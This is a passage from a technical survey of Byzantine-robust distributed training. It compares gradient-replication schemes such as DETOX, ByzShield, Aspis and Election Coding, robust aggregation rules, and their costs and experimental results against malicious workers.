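The third example shows that the attackers' behavior depends heavily on the payoffs. In the first two, log A falls without limit as A approaches zero, so complete rejection is the worst possible outcome for the attackers. The 0.3 in the third removes this penalty, so the attackers block every result. A saboteur who doesn't care about the reward could also block every result.

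Attackers gain nothing by joining under many false identities, because only the largest and smallest reports matter. If attackers supply both, the honest reports fall between them and the midpoint tends to be closer to the truth. Adding honest workers can even leave the server worse off, because the attackers adapt their false reports in response.

The original paper, *Game of Coding* (2024), covers one honest worker and one attacker. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (2026) extends the method to vectors, which gradients require, and *VISTA* (2026) applies it to training over many steps by adjusting the threshold and the learning rate. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise* (2026), Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali prove that attackers who know the true value gain nothing by adapting their false reports to it, because acceptance and error depend only on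 how far the reports are from that value. The proof assumes that the attackers can't see the honest workers' errors.

If honest copies of a gradient match bit for bit, Δ is zero and the server accepts a file only when all its copies are equal. An accepted gradient is then exact if at least one of the file's workers is honest, and attackers who want the reward must return the true gradient.

When honest reports do differ, the server needs to know the attackers' payoff to choose the best threshold. Alternatively, it can learn a good one by trying several and observing how often it accepts the results. This works if the attackers always maximise their immediate payoff. But they could misbehave during the trials to steer the server towards a threshold that benefits them later. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues list defending against this as an open problem.

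## Combining the votes into an update, and what training runs show

After the votes, the server has one winning gradient for each of the f files, and some of the winners may be false. If the server averages them, a single false winner lets the attackers control the update, just as one attacker can control the average of K workers' gradients. Suppose 24 of 25 winners equal 1 in some coordinate and the attackers set the last one to −49. The average is then −1, although only 4% of the files are distorted.

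The server therefore has to combine the winners with a robust aggregation rule. In this example, their median is still 1. The algorithm printed in Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy's ByzShield paper averages the winners, but the paper's text and experiments use the coordinate-wise median. The printed version would lose all protection once there were r′ attackers.

With fewer than r′ attackers, every winner is true, so averaging the winners gives the exact gradient, but taking their median usually doesn't. If one file has a gradient of 25 in some coordinate and the other 24 files have 0, the average is 1 but the median is 0, so that file doesn't affect the update in that coordinate. A server that always takes the median therefore usually misses the exact gradient even in steps with no false winners.

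### How many false winners each rule allows

The conditions for robust rules now apply to the f winners, c of which are false, instead of to the K workers and q attackers. A median works only if fewer than half of the winners are false. Multi-Krum needs at least 2c + 3 winners, and Bulyan at least 4c + 3.

A group assignment makes these conditions hard to meet because it reduces K inputs to K/r, so fifteen workers in groups of three produce five winners. Bulyan needs seven vectors to withstand a single false one, so two attackers in the same group are enough to rule it out. The next table shows the largest number of attackers for which each rule still meets its condition when an adversary picks the most harmful set of workers. It assumes 15 workers, with three copies of each file in the replicated schemes. The Aspis row also assumes that the server uses the corrected detection procedure.

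| Assignment | Vectors to combine | Median | Multi-Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replication | 15 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Groups of three | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| ByzShield | 25 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Aspis | 455 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

When the adversary chooses which workers to corrupt, replicating files within groups of workers does worse than no replication under all three aggregation rules. ByzShield does better than no replication only with Bulyan, which tolerates up to about a quarter false vectors, a fraction within the range where ByzShield reduces distortion.

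ByzShield's main experiments used 25 workers and five copies of each file. Groups of five would again leave five winners, so Multi-Krum could handle at most five chosen attackers and Bulyan two. (The paper says that Bulyan is unusable with groups from the first attacker on, but one or two attackers can't win a vote among five workers. It also says that Multi-Krum would need seven groups for nine attackers, where its own formula gives nine.)

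The aggregation rules' requirements are easier to meet when the attackers are random. With 45 workers in groups of three, five attackers can win at most two of the 15 votes. Multi-Krum then needs seven winning gradients and Bulyan needs 11, so the 15 votes supply enough for both.

Both of these rules, unlike a median, also require the server to choose a value for c in advance. A safe choice is the largest number of false winners the assignment allows, which may be much higher than the number in a typical step.

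### How far false winners move a median

As long as fewer than half of the winners are false, the median stays within the range of the true ones, but the false values can still move it. How far it moves depends on how many false values lie on one side, and hardly at all on how extreme they are. Attackers therefore only need to send values slightly beyond the point where the median ends up, which is why the small shifts of the ALIE attack work so well against it.

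If the true gradients in one coordinate follow a normal distribution and all the false ones lie on the same side, the average shift of the median can be calculated from the expected values of sorted normal samples. The table gives this shift for the 25-worker cluster, in standard deviations of the true gradients.

| Attackers | False without replication, of 25 | Shift | False with ByzShield, of 25 | Shift |
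|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.76 | 9 | 0.76 |

If the true gradient in a coordinate is smaller than the shift, the attackers can reverse the direction of the update there. They can also push in the same direction at every step. With three attackers, ByzShield makes the shift about a third as large, but with nine it doesn't change the shift's size.

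The standard deviation matters as much as the number of false winners. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples in a file, so at the same distortion fraction, the median is more accurate with larger files. With a batch of 750 images and 25 workers, each file has 30 images both under ByzShield and without replication. With groups of five workers, each file has 150 images, which reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

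### Averaging some of the winners first

DETOX reduces this variation by averaging before it applies a robust rule. The server randomly divides the winners into k sets, which Rajput and colleagues call vote groups, and averages the gradients in each. It then applies a rule such as the median to the k averages. A false winner corrupts the average of its vote group, so c false winners corrupt at most c of the k averages. The other averages are closer together than the individual winners because each covers more samples.

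Let σ² be the variance of the gradient of a single sample. The plain average of b honest samples has a typical error of σ/√b, and no rule can improve on that order of magnitude even without attackers. Rajput and colleagues prove that DETOX comes close to it. If k = 128 ln(1/δ) and the server takes the geometric median of the averages, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

error ≤ constant · σ · √(ln(1/δ)/b)

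where the error is the distance from the gradient over the whole training set. The theorem has the same conditions as their corollary on the number of false votes. The proof has four steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, there are so few false winners that they spoil at most an eighth of the k averages.
2. If the geometric median is more than about 1.06R from the true gradient, more than a quarter of the averages must be more than R from it. At least an eighth of the averages must then be honest and still more than R away.
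3. An honest average has variance σ²k/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that it is more than R = 4σ√(k/b) away is at most 1/16.
4. For an eighth of them to be that far away, twice the expected share would have to be. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most exp(−2k/16²), which equals δ for the chosen k.

The bound does not depend on K, and q affects it only through the number of copies. Rajput and colleagues contrast this with taking the median of the workers' own gradients. When a fixed batch is divided among more workers, each gradient comes from fewer samples and varies more. If there are about as many workers as samples in the batch, and a constant share of the workers are attackers, the median's error is around σ, however large the batch.

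The constants make the guarantee weak in practice. Multiplying out the proof gives a constant of 48. For 90% certainty, δ is 0.05, so the server needs 384 vote groups and the error can be up to 83σ/√b. Without attackers, an ordinary average would typically have that much error with a batch about 6,900 times smaller. For the coordinate-wise median, ln(d/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), so ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, would need about 2,500 vote groups. The experiments had only 15 winners.

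### A convergence theorem for Aspis

While the DETOX theorem is about a single update, Konstantinidis and colleagues prove a result about where training ends up. They adapt it from *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Let w* be the parameters that minimise the expected loss on new samples from the same source as the training data. After t steps, with high probability,

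‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ ρᵗ · ‖w₀ − w*‖ + constant · √(df/n)

ρ = ½ + ½ · √(1 − h²/(4H²))

Here h and H are the smallest and largest curvature of the expected loss. The theorem requires the following:

- At every step, the server uses the whole training set instead of a random batch, and it combines the winners with the geometric median.
- The samples are independent draws from one distribution, and extreme gradients are rare.
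- The expected loss is strongly convex, so h is positive and the loss rises at least as fast as a quadratic function on all sides of its minimum.
- Fewer than half of the winners are false, with some margin.
- The number of samples per file, n/f, is at least some constant times d · log(n/f), so a file normally has more samples than the model has parameters.

The first term in the bound shrinks by the factor ρ at each step. This term halves about every 10 steps if the curvature is the same in all directions, but takes about 1,100 steps to halve if H is ten times h.

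The second term doesn't shrink with more training. Each file has n/f samples, and √(df/n) is roughly the error expected from that many. Averaging over all the data would give an error of about √(d/n), so in this bound the files' errors do not cancel out. The bound therefore gets worse as the number of files grows. With 15 workers, Aspis uses 455 files instead of the 15 used without replication, which makes the second term about 5.5 times as large. However, having more files also makes the bound more likely to hold.

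This may exaggerate the disadvantage of small files, since an upper bound can be well above the actual error. The bound also applies only to steps where the server falls back on the median. When Aspis correctly identifies the attackers, it averages true gradients and can benefit from all the data.

The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in the experiments. Their losses aren't convex, and even a single file containing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would be far too small for the 11 million parameters of ResNet-18.

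### Linear regression

Konstantinidis and colleagues also tested Aspis on linear regression, which has a convex loss and is therefore closer to the theorem's setting. They generated 50,000 random samples for a model with 100 parameters, and simulated 15 workers with three copies of each file. They ran 100 simulations of up to 2,000 steps for each setting, and counted a run as converged if its final loss was below 0.1. An adversary chose which workers to corrupt so as to do the most harm. The baseline used no replication and took the geometric median of the workers' gradients.

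| Attack | Two or four attackers | Six attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed gradient | All methods converge, but the baseline needs at least 100 steps and the replicated schemes need fewer | Aspis converges within 30 steps, the baseline is much slower, and DETOX diverges in all 100 runs |
| Constant vector | The baseline is faster than Aspis, which is about as fast as DETOX | DETOX never converges |
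| ALIE | All methods converge, and the baseline is the slowest | All methods converge, and the baseline is the slowest |

DETOX fails under the first two attacks because six chosen attackers win three of its five votes, which leaves no honest majority for the median. It still converges under ALIE, probably because the labels contained no noise. Without noise, every sample's gradient is zero at the correct parameters, so the honest gradients become more alike as training approaches that point. ALIE keeps its false gradients within the spread of the honest ones, so they shrink too.

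For the same reason, these runs can't test the second term of the theorem. Aspis reached a loss of about 10⁻²³ under ALIE with six attackers, although its files were so small that √(df/n) is close to 1. With noisy labels, the files' gradients would still differ at the best parameters, and the number of files might matter. Each Aspis file also had only about 110 samples for 100 parameters, so the files meet the theorem's condition only if its unspecified constant is well below 1.

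Konstantinidis and colleagues also compared Aspis and Aspis+ against random attackers who changed every 50 steps. Aspis+ converged faster, while Aspis took about 280 steps but reached lower losses. Both final losses were around 10⁻²⁰ or less, so the difference has no practical importance.

### DETOX with 45 workers

In 2019, Rajput and colleagues trained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. They used r = 3 and 45 workers on Amazon's cloud, five of them attackers. The table shows test accuracy under ALIE, with each robust rule applied either directly to the workers' gradients or after DETOX's vote.

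| Rule | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, after the vote | CIFAR-100, no vote | CIFAR-100, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

(In their list of main findings, Rajput and colleagues credit DETOX with raising Bulyan's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 11% to 60%, but by their own table the higher figure belongs to the median.)

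They also tried signSGD, in which workers send only the sign of each coordinate and the server takes a majority vote on each sign. Attackers who always sent −1 reduced its accuracy to 34.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. With DETOX, it reached 78.8% and 40.4%. The reversed-gradient attack was much weaker, and the three rules in the table performed well against it even without the vote.

Only the median was applied in the order the theorem analyses, after averaging. Against ALIE, Rajput and colleagues averaged the 15 winners in three vote groups of five and took the median of the three averages. For Multi-Krum, they split the winners into sets of seven and eight, applied the rule to each set and averaged the two results. They applied Bulyan to all 15 winners at once. They also tried averaging before Multi-Krum and Bulyan, but this made the model less resistant to attacks.

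The improvements are far too large to be explained by small random differences between runs. How much the second stage contributed is less clear, because in about 60% of runs with random groups the five attackers never win a vote and so can't affect the model, and the paper doesn't report the number of false votes in each run. In the ALIE setup, two false votes in different vote groups would have corrupted two of the three averages and left the median without an honest majority, but this has only about a 2% chance of happening in a run.

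Part of the gap may come from different learning rates, which the researchers tuned for each method. On CIFAR-10 under ALIE, the best initial rate for the median was 0.1 with DETOX and about 0.002 without it. A low rate limits the damage an attacker can do but also slows learning.

### ByzShield with 25 workers

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy tested the same kind of training against an adversary who picks the most damaging set of attackers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and r = 5, and every method used a batch of 750 images. Each run lasted 13 epochs (passes through the training data), or about 870 steps.

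Under ALIE with three or five attackers, ByzShield's accuracy was on average at least 20 percentage points higher than that of the plain median and of DETOX with a median of averages. It also clearly beat Bulyan and Multi-Krum. When three attackers sent constant vectors, ByzShield was about 20 points ahead of the methods based on signSGD, and its lead was smaller with five attackers.

DETOX failed most clearly when nine attackers sent reversed gradients. They won three of its five votes, a distortion fraction of 0.6, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. Against ByzShield, the attackers won nine of 25 votes, and it still reached a relatively high accuracy.

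This comparison is fairer than most because all methods used the same batch size and number of epochs. But it uses worst-case attacks, which put DETOX at a severe disadvantage because its guarantee covers only random attackers. With 25 workers in groups of five, nine attackers win three votes in the worst case but an average of 1.2 when placed at random. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy argue that the worst case is a consistent basis for comparison and leave random attacks to future work.

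### Aspis and Aspis+

Konstantinidis and colleagues again trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this time for 16 epochs with three copies of each file. With 15 workers and two or four chosen attackers using ALIE, Aspis ended on average at least 35 percentage points ahead of the plain median and DETOX. It also did much better than Bulyan and Multi-Krum. Results with 21 workers were similar. Under inner-product manipulation, Aspis's lead grew with the number of attackers.

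Reversed gradients did far less harm. Most methods, including those without replication, reached about 80% accuracy, but DETOX failed when four attackers won two of its five votes. DETOX averages the winners in groups before taking a median, so two false winners can corrupt most of the averages. A plain median of the five winners should withstand two false ones.

The tests of Aspis+ used randomly chosen attackers that stayed the same for 50 steps. With 15 workers, Aspis+ was at least 15 points ahead of the other methods under the ALIE attack. With 25 workers, seven of which sent constant vectors, it beat signSGD-based methods by at least 20 points, and the margin was larger with nine attackers.

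The large lead of Aspis under ALIE is hard to interpret because its batches were so much bigger. All methods processed the training data 16 times, so a larger batch meant fewer updates:

| Method, 15 workers | Pictures per batch | Updates in 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No replication, DETOX | 480 | 1,667 |
| Aspis+ under ALIE | 770 | 1,039 |
| Aspis, most other attacks | 1,365 | 586 |
| Aspis under ALIE | 14,560 | 55 |

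Aspis had 455 files of 32 pictures each, while the workers without replication had one file of the same size each. Had those workers shared a batch of 14,560, each would have had about 970 pictures, and the standard deviation of their gradients would have been about 5.5 times smaller. That alone would have weakened ALIE, which keeps its corrupted gradients within this variation. Without such a run, we can't tell how much of Aspis's lead comes from comparing answers and how much from the bigger batch.

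However, Konstantinidis and colleagues blame the bigger batch for Aspis's weaker results under reversed gradients. With 21 workers under the ALIE attack, they used a batch of 3,990 for Aspis, only about six times that of the other methods, and it still clearly outperformed them.

The researchers repeated some of the ALIE runs with a second random seed. Aspis reached almost the same accuracy both times, while the other methods' accuracy varied noticeably. Two seeds are few, but a 35-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Many of the experiments ran on one machine that simulated the whole cluster. This shouldn't affect accuracy, because the server would receive the same vectors from real workers, but these runs can't show how a real network would behave.

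### How well the distortion fraction predicts accuracy

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy call the distortion fraction a good predictor of whether training converges. It clearly is when the fraction passes one half, as it did when DETOX collapsed. The fraction also explains why the plain median reached a higher accuracy than DETOX against three attackers sending reversed gradients. One of DETOX's five vote winners was false, compared with three of the plain median's 25 gradients. DETOX's larger files should have given it an advantage, but its higher share of false gradients seems to have mattered more.

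When the distortion fraction is below one half, the prediction is less reliable. With nine attackers sending reversed gradients, Multi-Krum without replication did better than ByzShield with a median, although both had nine false gradients out of 25. Something other than the distortion fraction, such as the aggregation rule, must explain the difference. In linear regression under the constant attack, the unreplicated baseline converged faster than Aspis, even though two attackers distorted 13% of the baseline's gradients and less than 1% of those in Aspis.

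The benefit of replication also depends on the attack. A scheme can tolerate many distorted files when the attack is weak, so reducing their number helps little. This is one reason the advantage of replication is largest under ALIE. ALIE was not designed against a vote followed by a median, and an adversary who knows the aggregation rule could design an attack for it. The distortion fraction is best used to compare assignments with the same aggregation rule and similar file sizes.

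### Newer rules and larger models

Replication can also reduce the variation between honest vectors instead of the number of false ones. In the method of Li and colleagues, which applies a robust rule without a vote, each worker averages the gradients of l of the K files. The variance of the honest vectors falls to at most

(K − l) / (l(K − 1))

times that of the individual files' gradients. With 100 workers and 20 files each, this is about 4%. Li and colleagues use rules whose squared error is at most some constant κ times the variance of the honest vectors, so the limit on the squared error falls to 4% as well. All the attackers' vectors still reach the rule, but they can't pull its result far from the honest ones. When the files differed more from each other, the advantage over the same rules without replication grew. They tested this only on linear regression, with 20 attackers who reversed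 their vectors and doubled them.

The server could also replace the median with a newer rule. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) proposes one with strong bounds on the error and a running time nearly linear in the input size. In its experiments, the rule neutralised many existing attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly when there was no attack.

Tests of robust aggregation have since extended to small language models. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) trained a 38-million-parameter model on short stories under four attacks and two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 under five attacks, with five random seeds for each comparison. Their workers don't share files. Each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its past gradients, which varies less than a single gradient. The server combines these vectors with a robust rule and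 then applies Muon, an optimiser that adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in all directions.

Muon's update has a fixed size, however large the combined vector is, so a false gradient that gets past the robust rule can turn the update in the wrong direction but can't ruin the model in one huge step. Under attack, Malinovsky and colleagues obtained better results with Muon than with SGD on images and text. A server that votes could get the same protection by keeping running averages of the winning gradients itself and applying Muon to their median.

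## Costs, and variants that send or compute less

With three copies of each file, the workers do three times as much gradient computation as they would without replication, however the files are assigned to workers. The assignment does change how many vectors each worker returns, which affects network traffic, the server's memory use and the smallest possible batch.

### Four assignments on one cluster

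The table compares the assignments for 15 workers and r = 3. The memory column assumes ResNet-18, which has 11,173,962 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one gradient takes up 44.7 MB, and the server receives Kl of them.

| Assignment | Files | Vectors per worker | Vectors in total | Server memory | Batch with 32 samples per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replication | 15 | 1 | 15 | 0.67 GB | 480 |
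| Groups of three | 5 | 1 | 15 | 0.67 GB | 160 |
| ByzShield (Latin squares) | 25 | 5 | 75 | 3.4 GB | 800 |
| Kirkman's block design | 35 | 7 | 105 | 4.7 GB | 1,120 |
| Aspis (all sets of three) | 455 | 91 | 1,365 | 61 GB | 14,560 |

Every file needs at least one sample, so the number of files is also the smallest possible batch size.

The memory figures assume that the server stores every copy before it votes. If honest copies match bit for bit, the server can instead keep one copy of each distinct vector and count how often it arrives. Without an attack, it stores only f vectors, a third of the figure in the table, but attackers can increase memory use by sending many different vectors. Large models still need a lot of memory. With 10 billion two-byte parameters, one gradient takes 20 GB, so 25 files need 500 GB and 455 files need 9.1 TB.

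The server also sends the current model to every worker, which takes 15 vectors under any assignment. Counting both directions, groups move 30 vectors per step, ByzShield 90 and Aspis 1,380. ByzShield's total traffic is therefore three times that of groups, although each worker sends five times as much. Over a 10-gigabit connection to the server, the workers' gradients alone would take about half a second with groups, 2.7 seconds with ByzShield and 49 seconds with Aspis.

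Traffic per step exaggerates the communication Aspis needs, because larger batches take fewer steps to cover the data. If each step uses f files of m samples, and r workers process each file, one pass through n training samples takes n/(fm) steps of fr vectors each. The workers send rn/m vectors per pass, which depends on the size of the files but not on their number. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 15 workers, groups had 96 pictures per file and sent about 1,560 vectors per pass. Aspis sent about 4,700 with files of 32 pictures, but 50,000 with files of three. Bigger files keep its traffic tolerable but also mean fewer updates per pass.

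If honest copies match exactly, all these schemes could reduce traffic by voting on hashes instead of full gradients. Each worker would first send a short cryptographic hash of each gradient. The server would take a majority vote on the hashes, request the full vector from one worker in the majority, and check that it matches the winning hash. This adds a round of messages but reduces the number of full vectors sent from fr to f. With 15 workers in groups of three, the workers would send five full vectors in total, compared with 15 in ordinary training.

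### Measured running times

Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy report training times for a cluster of 25 workers with five copies of each file. With three attackers using ALIE, the full run took 3.14 hours with a plain median, 4 hours with DETOX and 10.81 hours with ByzShield, or roughly 13, 17 and 45 seconds per step.

DETOX and ByzShield workers process the same number of pictures, five times as many as workers without replication, so the extra computation can't explain why ByzShield took 2.7 times as long as DETOX. A ByzShield worker computes and sends five separate gradients, and the server holds 25 votes instead of five. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, who trained on CPUs, cite the additional communication and suggest that GPUs could reduce the overhead. GPUs would speed up computing the gradients but not sending them, so the relative overhead could grow.

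Aspis also runs the clique search, which took a fraction of a second even in Konstantinidis and colleagues' simulations of 100 workers. A real Aspis cluster of that size would need 161,700 files with three copies of each, so the number of files becomes a problem long before the search does. Even with 15 workers and r = 3, the server has to compare three pairs of vectors for each of 455 files, or 1,365 pairs per step, while ByzShield's votes take at most 75 comparisons.

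### What a vote on signs tolerates

signSGD reduces traffic much further, because a sign takes one bit instead of 32. A ResNet-18 gradient shrinks from 44.7 MB to 1.4 MB. The server returns the majority's sign for each coordinate, which is equally short, and every worker moves each parameter by a fixed amount in that direction. An attacker has one vote per coordinate and can't dominate the update by sending huge numbers.

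The original analysis of signSGD covered only attackers who don't coordinate. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended it to attackers who collude and know the true gradient. The most harmful thing such attackers can do in a step is to vote against the true sign in every coordinate. Suppose a share α of the K workers do this, and each honest worker gets the sign right with probability p. The server then receives (1 − α)pK correct votes on average, and this exceeds half of the votes if

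α < 1 − 1/(2p)

Honest workers sometimes get gradient signs wrong because each sees a different random sample of the data. If they are always right, the vote withstands any minority of attackers. If they are right 75% of the time, it withstands attackers making up just under a third of the workers, and at 60%, only a sixth.

How often they do so depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S, the size of the true gradient in a coordinate divided by the standard deviation of the workers' estimates. If the noise is symmetric and has a single peak, then

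p ≥ ½ + S / (2√(4 + S²))

For S = 1, this guarantees that p is at least 72%, so the vote tolerates up to 31% attackers. For S = 0.1, the guaranteed tolerance is less than 5%. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, which makes sign voting easier to attack.

Mengoli and colleagues prove convergence with batches that contain as many samples per worker as the run has steps, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 10,000 samples per worker in every step. Such batches keep the noise low but would be impractical for most training runs. The theorem also treats p as one fixed number, although p differs between coordinates and falls towards one half wherever the gradient approaches zero.

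### A majority of majorities

Replication can make each honest vote more reliable. Suppose 60% of the files have a positive gradient in some coordinate. A worker with one random file reports a positive sign with probability 60%. If it instead reports the majority sign of five random files, the probability rises to 68%. By the formula above, this raises the share of attackers that the vote can withstand from 17% to 27%.

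Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) built a scheme on this idea in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*. They compare files to voters who may each vote at several polling stations, and workers to stations that report only their winner. For each coordinate, a worker sends one bit, the majority sign among its files' gradients, and the server takes the majority of the workers' bits. There are as many files as workers, so the average number of copies of each file, r, is also the average load per worker.

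Sohn and colleagues assume that the workers are honest and that attackers corrupt their messages on the way to the server. The same guarantees hold if the workers themselves are corrupt, since a corrupt worker can't send anything worse than a wrong bit in each coordinate.

In their random code, every worker receives every file with the same probability, independently of all other choices. They prove that the server's chance of getting a sign wrong approaches zero in large clusters, for any minority of attackers, if that probability is

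2√(C · ln K / K)

for some positive constant C. The number of copies then grows roughly with the square root of K. DRACO's 2q + 1 copies grow in proportion to K when attackers are a fixed share of the workers.

The random code needs fewer copies than DRACO only in fairly large clusters, above roughly 115 workers when 20% are attackers and C = 1. With 1,000 workers, it needs 166 copies and DRACO needs 401. In an example from Sohn and colleagues with the same share of attackers and the same C, 40 workers are enough to keep the error below 1%. By the formula, each of those workers needs about 24 of the 40 files, while DRACO needs 17 copies to withstand the same eight attackers and recovers the exact gradient.

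### A code that always finds the majority sign

The second version of Election Coding uses a fixed assignment, which guarantees that the server finds the same majority sign as it would without attackers, whatever the gradients are. The difficult case is a close election, in which the losing sign has (K − 1)/2 of the K files (K is odd). No matter how those files are distributed, the assignment must let at most (K − 1)/2 − q workers report the losing sign, because the attackers can add q votes to it.

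For five workers and one attacker, the construction gives:

- Worker 1 has file 1.
- Worker 2 has files 2, 3 and 4.
- Workers 3, 4 and 5 have all five files.

Suppose two files have a plus and three have a minus. Workers 3, 4 and 5 report a minus. Worker 1 reports a plus only if file 1 has one, and worker 2 only if at least two of its three files do. Both would report a plus only if there were three pluses, and there are two, so at most one of them reports the wrong sign. One attacker can raise the number of wrong votes to two out of five, which is not a majority.

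The workers have 19 files between them, so r is 3.8 on average. In general,

r = (K + 2q + 1)/2 − (⌊(K − 2q − 1)/(2q + 2)⌋ + ½) · (K − 2q − 1)/K

The next table applies this to 15 workers and compares it with DRACO's cyclic code.

| Attackers | Files per worker, fixed election code | Files per worker, DRACO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 3 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 5 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 9 |
| 5 | 12.9 | 11 |
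| 6 | 13.9 | 13 |

The election code takes more computation in every row, and the averages understate how much it slows synchronous training. Some workers always have all the files, so each step takes at least as long as one machine needs to compute the whole batch.

Groups of 2q + 1 workers would protect signs with less overhead. A vote within each group recovers that group's signs exactly, and the server can then take the majority over the groups. The result would be the majority sign over K/r large files instead of K small ones, and the signs of large files are less noisy.

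### Election Coding in practice

Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5, 9 or 15 GPU workers on Amazon's cloud and averaged each result over three runs. Attackers flipped the signs they had computed. This is slightly weaker than the worst possible attack, because an attacker whose own estimate is wrong then votes for the right sign.

With one attacker among five workers, two among nine or three among 15, the codes improved accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points over ordinary signSGD and nearly matched the accuracy of training without an attack. With more attackers, the improvement was 15 to 30 points. The table shows how many minutes training took to reach three levels of test accuracy.

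| Workers | Attackers | Copies r | 60% | 79% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Never | Never | Never |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 14 | 56 | 245 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 20 | 59 | 245 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 167 | 750 | Never |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 352 | 609 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 26 | 123 | 394 |

The row with 3.8 copies uses the fixed code designed for one attacker, which worked well even beyond its guarantee. All the other replicated rows use random codes with far fewer copies than the theory requires. With nine workers and an average of two copies, about one worker in ten gets no file, and about one file in ten goes to no worker.

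Replication slowed training less than the number of copies suggests. With five workers, the reported times are all multiples of about 4.8 minutes without replication, 7.0 minutes with 2.5 copies and 9.8 minutes with 3.8 copies. These are presumably the lengths of one epoch, so 2.5 copies made an epoch about one and a half times as long. When Sohn and colleagues halved the batch, workers computed 1.25 or 1.5 times as much as in ordinary signSGD, and the scheme still gained 20 to 30 points. With 1.5 times the computation, it also beat a median of full gradients without replication, which needs 32 times the traffic.

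Election Coding discards the size of each coordinate, which a vote on full gradients keeps. If three files have gradients of −1, −1 and 10 in some coordinate, their sum is positive but the majority sign is negative. Even a perfect vote on signs then moves the model the wrong way, which is why the convergence proofs assume symmetric noise. The server also finds it harder to identify attackers, since honest workers with different files can report different signs. However, rounding matters much less, because two honest computations that differ in their last digits still have the same sign unless the coordinate is almost zero. The workers therefore don't need bit-for-bit identical arithmetic.

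### One combined vector per worker

Each worker can also send the sum or average of its files' gradients, a single vector that keeps the magnitude of each coordinate. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule to the K vectors instead of voting on each file. Honest workers no longer send identical vectors, but their vectors are more alike because their files overlap.

Suppose worker 1 averages files 1, 2 and 3, and worker 2 averages files 2, 3 and 4. The shared files cancel when the server compares the two vectors:

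(g₁ + g₂ + g₃)/3 − (g₂ + g₃ + g₄)/3 = (g₁ − g₄)/3

Without replication, the gradients from two workers holding files 1 and 4 would differ by the full g₁ − g₄. With replication, even workers with no files in common produce more similar results, because averages vary less than single gradients.

This limits how far attacks such as ALIE can shift a vector without it differing detectably from the honest ones. If every worker has every file, the honest vectors are identical, so any altered vector differs from them.

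*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* spreads the files so that any two workers share about the same number of them. Each worker divides the gradient of every file by the file's number of copies and sends the sum. If all workers are honest, their vectors add up to the exact total gradient G. For nearly equal numbers of copies, the squared distance between any two honest vectors is at most

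8 · ((f − l)/K)² · (β² + ‖G‖²/f²)

where β is the furthest that any file's gradient can lie from the average file's. Without replication, and with f = K, the corresponding limit is 4β². The new limit reaches zero when every worker has every file, but it drops below 4β² only if each worker has more than 29% of them.

The paper also limits the error that remains after long training. Let C be a constant such that the rule's result is never further from the honest average than C times the distance of the most extreme honest vector. The average of ‖G‖² over the run then settles at no more than about

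β²f² · √2 · C(1 − l/f) / [1 − 2√2 · C(1 − l/f)]

This is zero when l = f, but it holds only if the expression in square brackets is positive. For the geometric median with 20% attackers, C is 2.67, so each worker would need at least 87% of the files. With almost no attackers, each worker would still need 82%.

In the experiments, each worker had 4% or 10% of the files, far outside the theorem's range, and the method still worked well. One test was a linear regression with 100 workers and 1,000 files of one sample each. Each worker had 40 files, so each file had four copies on average. With 10% of the workers reversing their vectors, training went almost as well as without attackers. A scheme that recovers the exact gradient with the server's help would need 11 copies of each file.

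In another of the regression tests, the method even did better than a server that was given the attackers' identities and dropped their vectors. That server used no replication, so dropping the vectors also lost the attackers' share of the data.

The paper's other task was recognising handwritten MNIST digits. The researchers divided the images into 100 files and gave ten files to each of 100 workers. The method did best whether each file contained a random mix of digits or images of only one digit. In the second case, the unreplicated median did worse than plain averaging because honest gradients differed so much that the median often selected false ones.

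### Shuffled files

Li and colleagues instead assign the files in a circle, as in DRACO's cyclic code. Before every step, the server shuffles the files and the workers' places in the circle. Every worker stores the entire training set in advance, so the server sends only the new numbering.

Li and colleagues prove that this assignment brings the average of the honest vectors as close as possible to the true average when the attackers are random. The proof depends only on every file having the same number of copies, so groups would do as well by this measure.

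Their limit on the remaining error is of the order

β² · √(κ(K − l)K / (l(K − q)q))

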